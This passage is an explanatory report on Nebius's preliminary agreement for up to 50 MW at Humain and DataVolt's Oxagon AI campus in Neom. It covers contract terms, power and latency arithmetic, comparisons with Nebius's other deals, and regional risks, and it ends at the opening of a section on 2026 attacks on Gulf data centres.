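# Nebius's preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Humain's Neom AI campus

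## The companies, the site and what a megawatt of data centre capacity means

On 22 October 2026, the Saudi state-backed AI company Humain and the data centre developer DataVolt announced a preliminary framework agreement with Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. Nebius would take up to 50 megawatts (MW) of capacity at a campus in Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The capacity would become available in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. On the same day, Humain announced that it would deploy up to 84 MW more of chips from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI hardware.

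A preliminary framework agreement sets out intended terms before the parties sign binding contracts, so Nebius has not yet ordered the 50 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) presented Nebius as the site's first customer. According to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*, Nebius would take half of the first 100 MW as an anchor customer, a first large customer whose commitment helps a developer finance and sell the rest. According to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026), that 100 MW is part of a first phase of 360 MW, and DataVolt plans an eventual 1.5 gigawatts (GW, or 1,500 MW) on the campus.

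### The parties

Nebius is what remained of the Russian internet group Yandex after it sold its Russian division in 2024. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, a few technology businesses were left, including an AI computing service, a developer of self-driving vehicles and an education platform. The company took the name Nebius, its shares resumed trading on Nasdaq, and Arkady Volozh returned to lead it. Its headquarters are in Amsterdam.

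Nebius's main business is renting out GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The industry calls such companies "neoclouds" to distinguish them from general cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A late 2025 news story carried by LexisNexis named CoreWeave as Nebius's larger rival and gave Nebius's third-quarter revenue that year as $146.1 million, up 355% on a year earlier. Singh reported in *Nebius powers past estimates* (August 2026) that Nebius had raised its 2026 target for contracted power to 5 GW and expected to deploy more than 1 GW a year from 2027. Not all contracted power is running, however, and the company has had trouble bringing it online. CFi.CN's short market report *Nebius获134MW数据中心新协议 AI算力增长获保障* (2026) put Nebius's full-year revenue guidance at $3.1 billion after a cut that the report attributed to deployment delays.

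The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to carry out the kingdom's AI ambitions. Humain works on data centres, cloud platforms and its own AI models. PIF keeps majority ownership under terms that bring in the oil company Saudi Aramco as a minority shareholder. Humain aims to build 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity across the country by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). The 2030 target is about four times the official capacity of all Saudi data centres in the first quarter of 2026, which was 467 MW according to the same article.

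DataVolt was founded in 2023. It is a wholly owned subsidiary of Vision Invest, a Saudi developer of public-private partnerships whose portfolio also includes the utility developers Acwa Power and Miahona, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026) describes DataVolt as a "developer, owner and operator" of digital infrastructure. Finishing the building on time depends more on DataVolt than on any other party, and the company has had only three years to build a record. Its parent's experience with utilities is somewhat reassuring because power is a large part of the job.

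Neom is a $500 billion development in north-west Saudi Arabia that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman presented in 2017. Oxagon is its industrial city and has a port. Under an agreement announced in February 2025, Oxagon leases the land for the data centre to DataVolt and provides infrastructure support (NEOM, 2025). It also offers access to the subsea cables that would carry data between the campus and customers abroad.

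### Who does what in a data centre deal

Turning an empty plot into a working AI service involves six roles. Somebody owns the land. Somebody builds the substation and the lines that connect it to the electricity grid. A developer puts up the building, with its internal power distribution, backup supply and cooling. Somebody buys and installs the GPUs, servers and network equipment. A cloud company runs the software that lets customers rent the machines by the hour or by the year. The final user trains an AI model on the machines or runs one for the public.

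One company can do several of these jobs, and deals differ most in who buys the chips. In colocation, one company provides the building, power and cooling, and the customer installs its own computers. *Nebius picks Harlow for £1.7 billion UK AI rollout* (Mitchell, 2026) describes what appears to be such a deal, in which Nebius is placing 22 MW of AI infrastructure at a campus owned by the British operator Kao Data under a 10-year agreement. Alternatively, the data centre's owner also buys the chips and rents out complete, running machines, which a neocloud can then offer to its own customers.

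At Oxagon the parties hold the roles as follows, with some gaps.

| Work | Who does it at Oxagon | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Oxagon, as landlord to DataVolt | Nothing of importance |
| Grid connection | Oxagon provides "infrastructure support" | Who builds and pays for the substations and lines |
| Building and cooling | DataVolt and Humain, jointly for the first 100 MW | How they divide ownership, and which of them would contract with Nebius |
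| Chips | Probably Nebius | Whether Humain would supply them instead |
| Cloud service | Nebius | Whether Humain would sell any of the service itself |
| Final user | Nebius's customers | Who they are |

The grid connection matters because Nebius cannot use a finished building without power. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes a loan of up to $373.3 million, which Humain signed in November 2026, for substations, transmission lines and grid connections. The loan is evidence that Humain expects to pay for grid work itself in some projects, but it does not show that Humain will do so at Oxagon.

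The Saudi companies Humain and DataVolt agreed in November 2025 to develop data centres together, according to w.media's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to jointly build multi-gigawatt AI data centers in Saudi Arabia* (2025). NEOM says Humain handles the AI side of the partnership, while DataVolt develops, finances, delivers and operates the infrastructure. This suggests that DataVolt would run the building day to day, but it does not settle who would owe Nebius compensation if the building were finished late.

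The largest gap concerns the chips. The best evidence for colocation is ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026), a Russian trade report based on the publication Datacenter Dynamics. It describes the deal as a lease and reports that Nebius plans to install Nvidia-based computing infrastructure there. This would fit Nebius's practice elsewhere. ServerNews lists sites that the company leases or intends to lease in Britain, France, Iceland, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States, in addition to the data centres it builds itself.

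One reason for doubt is that Arab News wrote that Nebius would "off-take" the capacity. Offtake, a term from energy contracts, is capacity that a customer has undertaken to buy, and it could mean rented chips as well as rented space. The term is also a little premature, since Nebius has so far signed only the framework. The other reason is that Humain buys Nvidia chips on its own account. Its 84 MW expansion comes to about 27,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of it is for an unnamed US customer. That is most likely a separate deal from Nebius's, despite the matching figure, because Nebius is a Dutch company and a journalist or press officer would be unlikely to call it American just because it is listed on Nasdaq.

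Colocation therefore seems more likely. If Nebius brings its own chips, it must order and pay for them and ensure that someone obtains US permission to send them to Saudi Arabia. It could also send them to another of its sites if Oxagon ran late, which would limit its losses and make it easier to leave the deal. If Humain supplies the chips, it takes on most of that work and risk, and Nebius becomes a tenant with little of its own money invested in the building.

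The final users are unknown. Elsewhere, Nebius's customers have included some of the largest technology companies. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Meta would pay Nebius up to that sum over five years, including $12 billion for dedicated capacity from early 2027. Nothing connects Meta with Oxagon, but the example shows that a neocloud may have a buyer for its capacity before the capacity exists. A similar buyer at Oxagon would make the 50 MW considerably more credible.

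### What 50 MW means

The industry measures data centres by power because power and cooling limit how many chips a building can hold. Floor area is a poor guide to capacity, and a count of chips goes out of date with each new generation. The usual unit is the megawatt of IT load, which is one million watts of electrical power available to the computing equipment itself.

A data centre draws more than this from the grid. Cooling takes most of the extra, and some power turns to heat in transformers and backup systems before it reaches a computer. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power that a data centre draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead at all. To get from IT load to grid demand, one multiplies:

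grid demand = IT load × PUE = 50 MW × 1.4 = 70 MW

The PUE of 1.4 is an assumption, not a figure from Oxagon. The same computers would need 60 MW from the grid with a PUE of 1.2, and 80 MW with a PUE of 1.6. At 1.4, the first 100 MW at Oxagon would need a 140 MW connection, and the whole 360 MW phase would need 504 MW. Singh equates 1 GW with the electricity use of roughly 750,000 American homes, so 70 MW is enough for about 50,000 homes.

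The October reports give Nebius's share as 50 MW of "capacity", which could mean IT load or total power, and a binding contract would have to define the term. Two other Nebius deals were reported as IT capacity. The news agency dpa-AFX, in *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers* (2026), reported a binding agreement in September for 50 MW "of IT capacity", and according to CFi.CN, the 134 MW that Nebius leased from Mega Or at the end of November is also IT capacity. IT load is the natural reading at Oxagon too, given how the industry quotes sizes. If the 50 MW turned out to be total power, the computers would get only about 36 MW at a PUE of 1.4, and the number of chips would shrink in proportion.

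Fifty megawatts equals about 11% of the data centre capacity that Saudi Arabia had in early 2026, enough to make Nebius a significant customer for Humain and for the country. It is only around 1% of the power that Nebius hopes to have under contract by the end of the year, but the revenue could be substantial. Singh reported that Nebius's recent AI cloud deals carry annual contract values above $20 million per megawatt. At that rate, a full 50 MW would bring in more than $1 billion a year, though capacity at Oxagon may well sell for less. Humain still seems to need the agreement more than Nebius does, so Nebius probably has more freedom to delay, shrink or drop it.

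### The steps from framework to running chips

Several things have to happen before the 50 MW runs, and some of them can happen at the same time. DataVolt and Humain began construction before they announced any customer, and a buyer can order chips while the building is still going up. Because the framework is for "up to" 50 MW in phases, partial success is also possible: one hall might open with 10 or 20 MW while the rest waits. For any given megawatt, though, every step has to succeed. In rough order they are:

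1. Nebius decides that it wants capacity in Saudi Arabia on the terms available and signs a binding capacity agreement, meaning a lease or service contract that obliges it to pay and the provider to deliver.
2. Lenders and shareholders commit the money for the building, the grid connection and the chips.
3. DataVolt and Humain complete the first data hall and its cooling. In August NEOM expected the first 100 MW in 2028, somewhat later than the start date in the Nebius announcement.
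4. The grid connection goes live with enough power for the computers and the overhead, or about 70 MW for the full 50 MW in the example above.
5. Nebius or Humain orders the GPUs, and Nvidia allocates them to the order.
6. The US Commerce Department grants an export licence, which is permission to send controlled chips to a given country or user. Saudi Arabia does not have the export status that the United States recently gave to the United Arab Emirates, as Hancock notes.
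7. The chips arrive, and engineers install them, connect them and test them under load.
8. Nebius accepts the capacity, starts paying for it and opens it to customers.

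## What the October 2026 agreement says and what would make it binding

The companies have disclosed Nebius's role as anchor customer, the ceiling of 50 MW and the phased start in the fourth quarter of 2027, but little else about the framework. They have not published a price, a contract length or a minimum capacity that Nebius must take.

### How firm the disclosed terms are

The reports differ in how settled they make the deal sound. Arab News wrote in its headline that Nebius "becomes" Humain's customer, but its photo caption describes only what Nebius would do "under the proposed framework", a phrase Telecompaper also uses. According to ServerNews, a DataVolt representative said the company had reached an advanced stage of talks with Nebius within six weeks of starting construction. That pace suggests serious interest on both sides, although the talks were not over.

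"Framework agreement" has no fixed legal meaning. In some industries it is a binding master contract under which a customer later places orders, but Humain has used the term much more loosely. In January 2026 Humain and Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund announced a "Strategic Financing Framework Agreement" of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 MW of data centres, and their release, carried by Business Wire (2026), described the financing terms as non-binding. The word "preliminary" in the Nebius announcement suggests that agreement is non-binding too. Parts of such a document may still bind the parties, typically promises to keep information confidential or to negotiate with nobody else for a few months. But it would not normally entitle Humain to rent or Nebius to a data hall.

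"Up to 50 MW" sets a maximum but no minimum, so Nebius could sign for 10 MW and the October announcement would still be accurate. The phasing gives a date for the first phase but not the last, so one small hall in December 2027 would meet it, even if the rest followed in 2029. The term "anchor customer" describes a hoped-for role and adds no obligation.

The most informative term is that Nebius's share would come from the 100 MW already under construction, not from the other 260 MW of the first phase. The agreement therefore does not depend on a building that nobody has started.

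Humain and DataVolt announced the agreement, and Neom also published a statement about it. Nebius does not appear to have issued one. Humain may have a greater need for the publicity, or Nebius's management may consider the framework too tentative to present to shareholders. Either way, Nebius seems to attach less weight to the agreement than its partners do.

### What remains open, and who gains from that

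Nebius probably has not yet promised Humain a minimum payment. Lenders look for such a promise, so Humain would have had a strong reason to disclose one. The signed document may still contain agreed terms that the companies have not published.

A colocation customer usually pays rent for each megawatt it reserves, plus the cost of electricity. The contract has to specify who pays for the electricity used by cooling and other overhead. For 50 MW of IT load, every 0.1 of PUE adds 5 MW to grid demand, or about 44 gigawatt-hours a year in continuous use. Customers often ask for a cap on the PUE they can be charged for, so that the landlord pays for any overhead above it. Until the price is fixed, either side could gain or lose as market rents change. Arkady Volozh, who runs Nebius, argued in August that the AI computing market remained undersupplied, according to CTech, an Israeli business news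 site. If Volozh is right, rents are likely to rise and Nebius would do better to fix its price soon.

**Length.** A longer contract lets the owner spread the cost of the building over more years of certain income. Mega Or, an Israeli property company that builds data centres for Nebius, estimated its construction cost at $11 million per megawatt, as CTech reported. The figure for Oxagon may differ, but it serves for an illustration. To recover $11 million without counting interest, running costs or profit, an owner needs:

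- $2.2 million per megawatt a year over 5 years
- $1.6 million over 7 years
- $0.9 million over 12 years

With a short contract, Humain and DataVolt must either charge more or accept the risk of having to find another tenant in a remote new city. Nebius would prefer a short commitment with an option to extend, which would let it stay if rents have risen and leave if they have fallen.

The minimum commitment is the most important term for judging whether the 50 MW is firm. Under a "take or pay" clause, a customer that reserves 30 MW pays for all 30 MW even if it uses less. Without such a clause, Nebius has something close to a free option. It can take the capacity if demand is strong and the chips are allowed into the country, and decline it otherwise, while Humain and DataVolt carry the cost of construction.

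**Delay.** Data centre contracts usually set a delivery date, compensation for each day or month of lateness, and a final date after which the customer may cancel. The usual compensation may be inadequate for Nebius. Singh reported that Nebius's recent cloud contracts bring in $20 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a month's delay to 50 MW would postpone about $83 million of revenue. A month's rent for the same space would be about $6.5 million, based on the seven-year figure above. A real rent would be higher, but excusing Nebius from paying it would still cover only a small part of the loss, especially if Nebius had already bought chips for the site.

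Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported in November that delays had hurt Nebius in a quarter when its revenue rose 571%, so the company will probably ask for strong protection against them at Oxagon. DataVolt can hardly promise a date with heavy penalties until its own suppliers have made firm promises. Its arrangement for LG Electronics to supply the cooling began as a memorandum of understanding in September 2025, according to MEED. DataVolt therefore gains from leaving this clause open for as long as it can.

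Exclusivity is the only open term that could cause Nebius to lose the site. Humain can promise to hold the 50 MW for Nebius, and Nebius can promise not to negotiate for similar space elsewhere in Saudi Arabia. Nebius might also want first refusal on the other half of the 100 MW. If Humain has made no promise, it could offer the space to someone else, and it has an unnamed American customer for another 50 MW of computing. The risk looks small for now, because the campus has no other announced tenant and Humain has little reason to turn Nebius away.

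Even a signed contract can include conditions precedent, which are events that must happen before the main obligations begin. Nebius would want a US export licence to be one of them, because otherwise it could end up paying rent for halls that it could not legally fill with the chips it had chosen. Humain and DataVolt might want to make the contract conditional on their financing. An unmet condition could release the parties, so a headline calling the contract "binding" would not by itself mean that Nebius had to pay.

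Taken together, the open terms leave Humain and DataVolt with a named prospect but no income that a lender could count on.

### From framework to binding contract

The next step is due diligence, the checks each side makes before committing. Nebius's engineers would examine the electrical design, the fibre routes out of Neom, and whether the cooling can handle dense racks of GPUs. Its lawyers would review DataVolt's lease from Oxagon and establish which company would be the landlord. Humain and DataVolt would check whether Nebius can pay for the whole contract, and might ask for a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company. Almost none of this is visible from outside. At most, a Nebius executive might mention the site when presenting quarterly results.

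The parties then usually write a term sheet, a few pages with the main commercial numbers. The October framework may already include some of these. A term sheet is mostly non-binding too, but if one leaked or the companies made a second announcement, readers could recognise it by a contract length and a firm number of megawatts in place of "up to".

The binding document would be either a lease, which is the usual form for colocation, or a service agreement. Under a service agreement, the provider promises a result, such as cooled and powered racks with a stated level of availability or, if Humain supplied the chips, working machines. The customer often receives credits if availability falls below that level. Signing is the most visible step before the end of construction, because both sides would want to announce it.

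News of a signed contract can still emerge through the provider's disclosures. *Mega Or to provide data center services to Nebius*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Mega Or disclosed a large contract with an unnamed client and did not respond when Globes asked who it was, but Nebius confirmed the details. At Oxagon, the provider's side is less likely to reveal a contract inadvertently, because Humain belongs mainly to a state fund and DataVolt to a private parent. Nebius's announcements and stock exchange filings are therefore the better place to look.

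Nebius's headline figure for contracted power will not help much in showing whether the agreement has become binding, because 50 MW is too small to stand out in a total measured in gigawatts. A list of contracted sites that included Oxagon would be strong evidence that it has.

After signing, the parties work to meet the contract's conditions. Loans and export licences sometimes become public, but a board's approval or a landlord's consent usually does not. If the contract sets a deadline and the conditions are not met by then, one or both parties can normally withdraw without penalty. Outsiders might learn of a withdrawal only when Nebius stops including the site in its presentations.

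The last step is acceptance testing. Before any GPUs arrive, contractors connect load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power as the computers would. They run the hall at full load, cut the grid supply and check that the batteries and generators take over and the cooling continues without interruption. The customer's engineers watch the tests and sign to accept the hall. In colocation, rent usually starts around this point, and the customer then installs and tests its own machines, which can take weeks or months more.

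This leaves room for confusion about the fourth quarter of 2027. Humain could truthfully announce then that it had handed a finished hall to Nebius, even if no chips were running in it. The clearest sign of a working service would be Nebius listing a Saudi location where its customers can rent machines.

### How Nebius's binding deals compare

The closest comparison is Nebius's agreement with AIB Data Centers, also for 50 MW, which it signed three weeks before the Oxagon announcement. A report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, *AIB Data Centers与Nebius签署协议 将在美国东南部提供50MW AI数据中心容量* (2026), places the capacity in the south-eastern United States, probably in two data halls. Nebius announced that deal itself and called it binding, according to *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers*. So Nebius publicises deals of this size once it has signed them, which makes its apparent silence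 about Oxagon more significant. It also suggests that the word "preliminary" was a deliberate choice.

Nebius's contracts with Mega Or show the terms it accepts when it commits. CFi.CN reports three contracts, the first two totaling 88 MW, which matches an 8 MW site at Modi'in plus the 80 MW that Nebius added around January 2026. The two larger contracts compare with Oxagon as follows.

| Deal | Status | Capacity | Length | Delivery |
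|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega Or, around January 2026 | Contract | 80 MW at two sites | 5 years, with an option to extend | In stages from the third quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 |
| Mega Or, November 2026 | Contract | 134 MW at two sites | 7 years, with a 5-year option | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Oxagon, October 2026 | Preliminary framework | Up to 50 MW | Undisclosed | In phases from the fourth quarter of 2027 |

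Both Mega Or contracts specify an amount of power, a length and a completion date. CTech reported that the earlier one split the power between Masmiyya (22 MW) and Beit Shemesh (58 MW) and let Nebius extend on the same terms. The Oxagon agreement, by contrast, gives a start date and a maximum of 50 MW. If Nebius signs a contract there, a reasonable guess at the length is five to seven years with an option to extend, though Nebius might ask for a shorter term because the location is new and carries more political and construction risk.

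CFi.CN reported that customer prepayments would cover all of the capital spending under the November contract. This seems to mean that Nebius's own customers will pay in advance, and if so, Nebius had buyers for the capacity before it committed to the lease. No similar prepayment is publicly known for Oxagon, and one would be better evidence of a firm commitment than another press release from Humain.

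The Mega Or deals also give a rough idea of timing. In the earlier one, the first capacity was due about six to eight months after signing. In the November contract, completion is due about 16 to 19 months after signing. If Oxagon matched the faster deal, Nebius would have to sign by about the middle of 2027 to receive its first hall before the end of that year. DataVolt is already building, so construction does not depend on a signature, but Nebius has to settle the layout and cooling for its racks and arrange the chips. Nebius had also worked with Mega Or before, which presumably saved time. Without a binding contract by mid-2027, the announced start date will be hard to believe.

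### Nebius as the "first customer"

Arab News called Nebius the first customer for the planned campus at Oxagon, which is accurate if a company with a preliminary agreement counts as a customer. It also called the agreement the "first commercial milestone for Humain", a broader claim that is hard to reconcile with Humain's own earlier announcements.

Humain had announced several large customer arrangements eleven months before, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington in November 2025. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, described them at the time:

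- Luma AI, a video-generation startup, would take the output of a 100 MW data centre that Humain planned to build through a joint venture with the US technology companies AMD and Cisco. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, presented Luma as the venture's first client. Luma would also be the anchor customer of Project Halo, a group of data centres with an eventual capacity of 2 GW.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would work with Humain on a network of data centres, starting with a 500 MW facility.
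- Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI chips in a dedicated facility.

Humain's earlier deals used similar language. Luma was an "anchor customer", the AWS figure was given as "up to" an amount, and the xAI deal was a "framework agreement", according to Parvathy S in *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*. Humain evidently uses these terms early in a relationship, so they don't indicate that Nebius is close to signing.

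It is unclear whether the three arrangements have since become binding contracts. If Luma, xAI or AWS had begun paying for capacity, it would be odd to call the Nebius agreement Humain's first commercial milestone. This is only weak evidence against the earlier deals, since the phrase may just be loose writing. Any lack of results is better explained by the time it takes to build data centres. Humain and its partners planned to start building the first stage of Luma's data centre only in 2026, so it could hardly have been serving customers by October. The xAI facility alone would be larger than all the data centres Saudi Arabia had in early 2026 combined. It would be unfair to call these deals failures, but they do not yet show that Humain can turn announced customers into paying ones.

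The Luma deal also came with an investment from Humain, which led a $900 million funding round in Luma at the same time as Luma agreed to become its customer. Luma could therefore be spending some of Humain's own money on computing, which makes the deal weaker evidence of outside demand. Humain and Nebius have disclosed no such investment, so Nebius's interest, though preliminary, is a better sign that a company free to go elsewhere sees some value in the site.

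Nebius's plan is also smaller and more definite than the others. It involves a tenth as much power as the first xAI facility, at a named site where work has begun, and it has a target quarter. These are reasons to expect more from it than from a typical Humain framework.

Humain has turned at least one framework into physical work, at the same campus. Construction at Oxagon began about nine months after Humain's November 2025 agreement with DataVolt, and Middle East AI News describes the groundwork as putting that agreement into effect. The precedent is limited because the two Saudi companies were agreeing to build something together, and neither had to persuade a foreign customer to pay for it. If the Nebius framework took as long to become a contract, it would be signed in July 2027, at most five months before the end of the promised quarter.

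## Why an AI cloud company would choose Saudi Arabia, and what speaks against it

Nebius has several alternatives to Oxagon. ServerNews lists an operating data centre at Mäntsälä in Finland, a 240 MW project at Béthune in northern France, a planned site at Independence, Missouri, and a gigawatt-scale project in Pennsylvania, besides space Nebius leases from other owners. S&P Global (2026) identified the Missouri and Pennsylvania campuses as the main support for the company's expansion targets.

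The table below compares the locations on five measures. The electricity prices are rough 2024 averages for industrial users, except the Saudi price, which comes from the official 2018 tariff. Large data centres negotiate their own terms, so these prices are useful for ranking the countries but not for estimating a project's costs. The network figure is the shortest physically possible time for data to travel to Frankfurt, one of Europe's main internet hubs, and back. An "adequacy decision" is a finding by the European Union that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely.

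| Location | Capacity and timing | Electricity, US cents per kWh | Minimum round trip to Frankfurt | Legal exposure | Physical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxagon | Up to 50 MW from late 2027, if signed | About 5 | 34 ms | Saudi law, no EU adequacy decision | In range of Iranian and Yemeni drones and missiles |
| Finland | Mäntsälä running, Lappeenranta to follow | About 8 | 16 ms | EU law | Low, though Lappeenranta is near the Russian border |
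| France | Leased space in Paris, 240 MW under construction at Béthune | Between Finland and the UK | 4 ms | EU law | Low |
| UK | Leases in London, Harlow and Wales | About 30 | 6 ms | UK law, EU adequacy decision | Low |
| Israel | 80 MW due by early 2027, 134 MW in 2028 | Between Finland and the UK | 30 ms | Israeli law, EU adequacy decision | High |
| United States | Several leases, two very large campuses planned | About 8 | 64 ms from New Jersey | US law, EU adequacy only for certified companies | Low |

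Oxagon's only advantage over the other sites is cheaper electricity. Its relatively late opening is less of a drawback because Nebius's other projects are slipping. According to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), some of the capacity Nebius rents, including later phases in New Jersey, has moved to the first half of 2027. Nebius is short of space now and wants to add more than a gigawatt a year, so it has reason to consider almost any building that might open in 2027.

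### The case for exporting computing power

DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, expects Saudi Arabia to become one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, much as it is of oil. His argument rests on energy, connectivity and geography, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). Nanda told Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, that DataVolt would sell all of the planned 1.5 GW abroad, using existing subsea cables and cheap renewable energy. Neom's chief executive, Aiman Al-Mudaifer, made a similar case, arguing that securing power, land and connectivity was becoming critical to the economics of AI computing, as MEED reported. Oxagon already has industrial land zoned for the purpose.

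It makes sense to build a data centre where electricity is cheap and send the results to users over optical fibre, because sending the electricity itself across a sea requires expensive cables and loses some of the power. Whether Oxagon is a good choice for Nebius depends on how much the cheap electricity is worth, how far away the users are, and the location's other advantages and drawbacks.

**Energy.** The 2018 tariff for Saudi industry was 18 halalas per kilowatt-hour, or about 4.8 US cents. Saudi solar auctions have produced prices under 1.5 cents, but these cover only daytime power, and a data centre also has to pay for power at night and for the grid. DataVolt has not published the price at Oxagon, so the industrial tariff is the better guide.

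With the 70 MW of grid demand assumed earlier for a full 50 MW of computers, a year's consumption is:

70 MW × 8,760 hours = 613,200 MWh, or about 613 million kWh

Each additional cent per kilowatt-hour therefore adds about $6.1 million a year. Nebius would pay $29 million a year at 4.8 cents, $49 million at the American or Finnish price of 8 cents, and about $184 million at the British price.

Nebius would thus save about $20 million a year on electricity compared with Finland or the United States. ServerNews reports that Nebius's contracts from the third quarter of 2026 are worth more than $25 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 50 MW would bring in more than $1.25 billion a year, and the electricity saving equals about six days of that revenue. Not all of that revenue is profit, and Nebius may earn less per megawatt at Oxagon, but opening a month late could easily lose it more than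 it would save in a year of cheaper electricity.

Heat reduces the advantage further. ABI Research's *From Petro Capital to Data Capital* lists expensive cooling and the need to modernise the grid among the main challenges for data centres in the Gulf. If a Finnish site ran at a PUE of 1.15 and Oxagon at 1.4, the Saudi saving would shrink from $20 million to about $11 million. Cooling with seawater, which DataVolt plans, might recover some of that. Compared with Britain, the saving is still large, at about 12% of revenue before allowing for cooling. Oxagon's price advantage is therefore greatest over places that Nebius has chosen for other reasons, such as being close to British customers.

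**Connectivity.** Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The shortest possible round trip is therefore:

minimum round trip = 2 × distance ÷ 200,000 km per second

This is one millisecond (ms) per 100 km. Real cables follow coastlines and pass through intermediate stations, so the right-hand column of the next table assumes a route 1.5 to 2 times as long as the straight line.

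| From Oxagon to | Straight-line distance | Minimum round trip | Likely round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 3,400 km | 34 ms | 50–70 ms |
| London | 4,000 km | 40 ms | 60–80 ms |
| Nairobi | 3,200 km | 32 ms | 50–65 ms |
| Mumbai | 3,900 km | 39 ms | 60–80 ms |
| Singapore | 7,800 km | 78 ms | 115–155 ms |
| New York | 9,500 km | 95 ms | 145–190 ms |

These are estimates, and a poor route could be slower. They support Nanda's claim about Europe, East Africa and India, which are all within a tenth of a second. Singapore is far enough away that a data centre in South-East Asia would serve it better.

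The region has plenty of cables. PwC's *Unlocking the data centre opportunity in the Middle East* names 2Africa and SMW6, which connect Asia, the Middle East and Europe, and the Blue and Raman systems, which link Italy, Greece, Israel and India. However, neither Humain nor DataVolt has announced which systems would serve the campus or how many separate routes it would have. Nebius would need to know both before signing.

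**Geography.** A position between three continents is useful mainly because it shortens the cables, which is partly the connectivity argument again. The location also offers room to build. Large sites with spare grid capacity have become hard to find in much of Europe, and Nanda promised Martin a 100 MW facility within 13 months, which would be about October 2027. If DataVolt managed this, speed would be a much better reason to choose Oxagon than cheap electricity. There is reason to doubt it, because the plans have already shrunk. In February 2025, Neom and DataVolt intended to have 1.5 GW there by 2028, according to the energy newsletter MEES.

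The comparison with oil has another weakness, which matters more to Saudi Arabia than to Nebius. The kingdom keeps most of the price of each barrel of oil it exports. If Nebius brings its own chips, the Saudi side earns the rent and the payment for electricity. Using the earlier illustrative five-year rent of $2.2 million per megawatt, plus about $0.6 million for electricity, the Saudi share would be around a tenth of the $25 million that Nebius might charge its customers. At twice the rent, it would be a fifth. Most of the rest would pay for American chips and Nebius's service. Humain would keep more if it owned the chips, which may be one reason it also buys its own.

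### Which AI work can be done far from its users

Training is the workload best suited to a remote site. A training run can last for weeks, and the chips exchange data constantly with each other but hardly at all with the outside world. The customer sends in the training data and gets back a finished model. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours, whether the network's round-trip delay is 5 ms or 100 ms. But the chips for one run need to be close together, so Nebius could not simply combine Oxagon and its Finnish site into a single machine. The 50 MW would have to be useful by itself.

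Distance also matters little for batch work, such as summarising a company's archive overnight or producing synthetic data for another model. The same is true of most work by AI agents. If an agent made 200 calls in sequence from Frankfurt to a model at Oxagon, a 60 ms round trip for each call would add 12 seconds to a job that might take an hour.

A European user of an ordinary chatbot would also probably not notice another 60 ms of delay, because the chatbot often takes half a second or more to show its first word and then streams the rest continuously.

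Delay matters more in spoken conversation, where people leave gaps of only about 200 ms between turns and the software has to recognise speech, generate a reply and voice it within a similar time. It also matters for interactive video, robot control, financial trading and code completion that reacts to every keystroke. For these uses, Nebius would do better to use France, Britain or a site near the user.

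Distance alone therefore rules out only a small part of the market. A large customer training AI models would suit Oxagon better than thousands of small firms running live services. Such a customer could also cope more easily with an interruption, as long as it kept copies of its work elsewhere.

### Damage to the Red Sea cables

Cables under the Red Sea carry much of the data traffic between Europe and Asia, and ships have damaged them repeatedly. In February 2024, the AAE-1, EIG and Seacom cables broke off the coast of Yemen. The probable cause was the anchor of the *Rubymar*, a cargo ship abandoned after a Houthi missile hit it. One network operator estimated that the damage affected a quarter of the traffic between Asia and Europe. Repairs took months, partly because the cable operators needed permission to work in Yemeni waters.

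On 6 September 2025, two more cables, SMW4 and IMEWE, failed near Jeddah, slowing internet connections in India, Pakistan and the Gulf. Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud that traffic through the Middle East might take longer, but it rerouted the traffic and the service continued.

Both breaks were far south of Oxagon. Traffic from the campus to Europe would normally go north through Egypt and the Mediterranean, avoiding both places. Similar damage would do more harm to the connections to India and East Africa, which weakens the claim to serve three continents. That matters less if Nebius mainly wants European customers. The northern route is also at risk because many cables cross Egypt close together. A land route through Jordan or Israel would provide some protection, if politics allowed DataVolt to use one.

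The danger to the building is more serious than a cable failure, which would most likely slow or interrupt the service without damaging the chips. A training run could even continue while the site was offline.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres and their consequences

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, starting a war in which Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host US bases. The strikes hit Amazon's AWS data centres, among other buildings, and caused the first large physical losses at a cloud provider in the Gulf.

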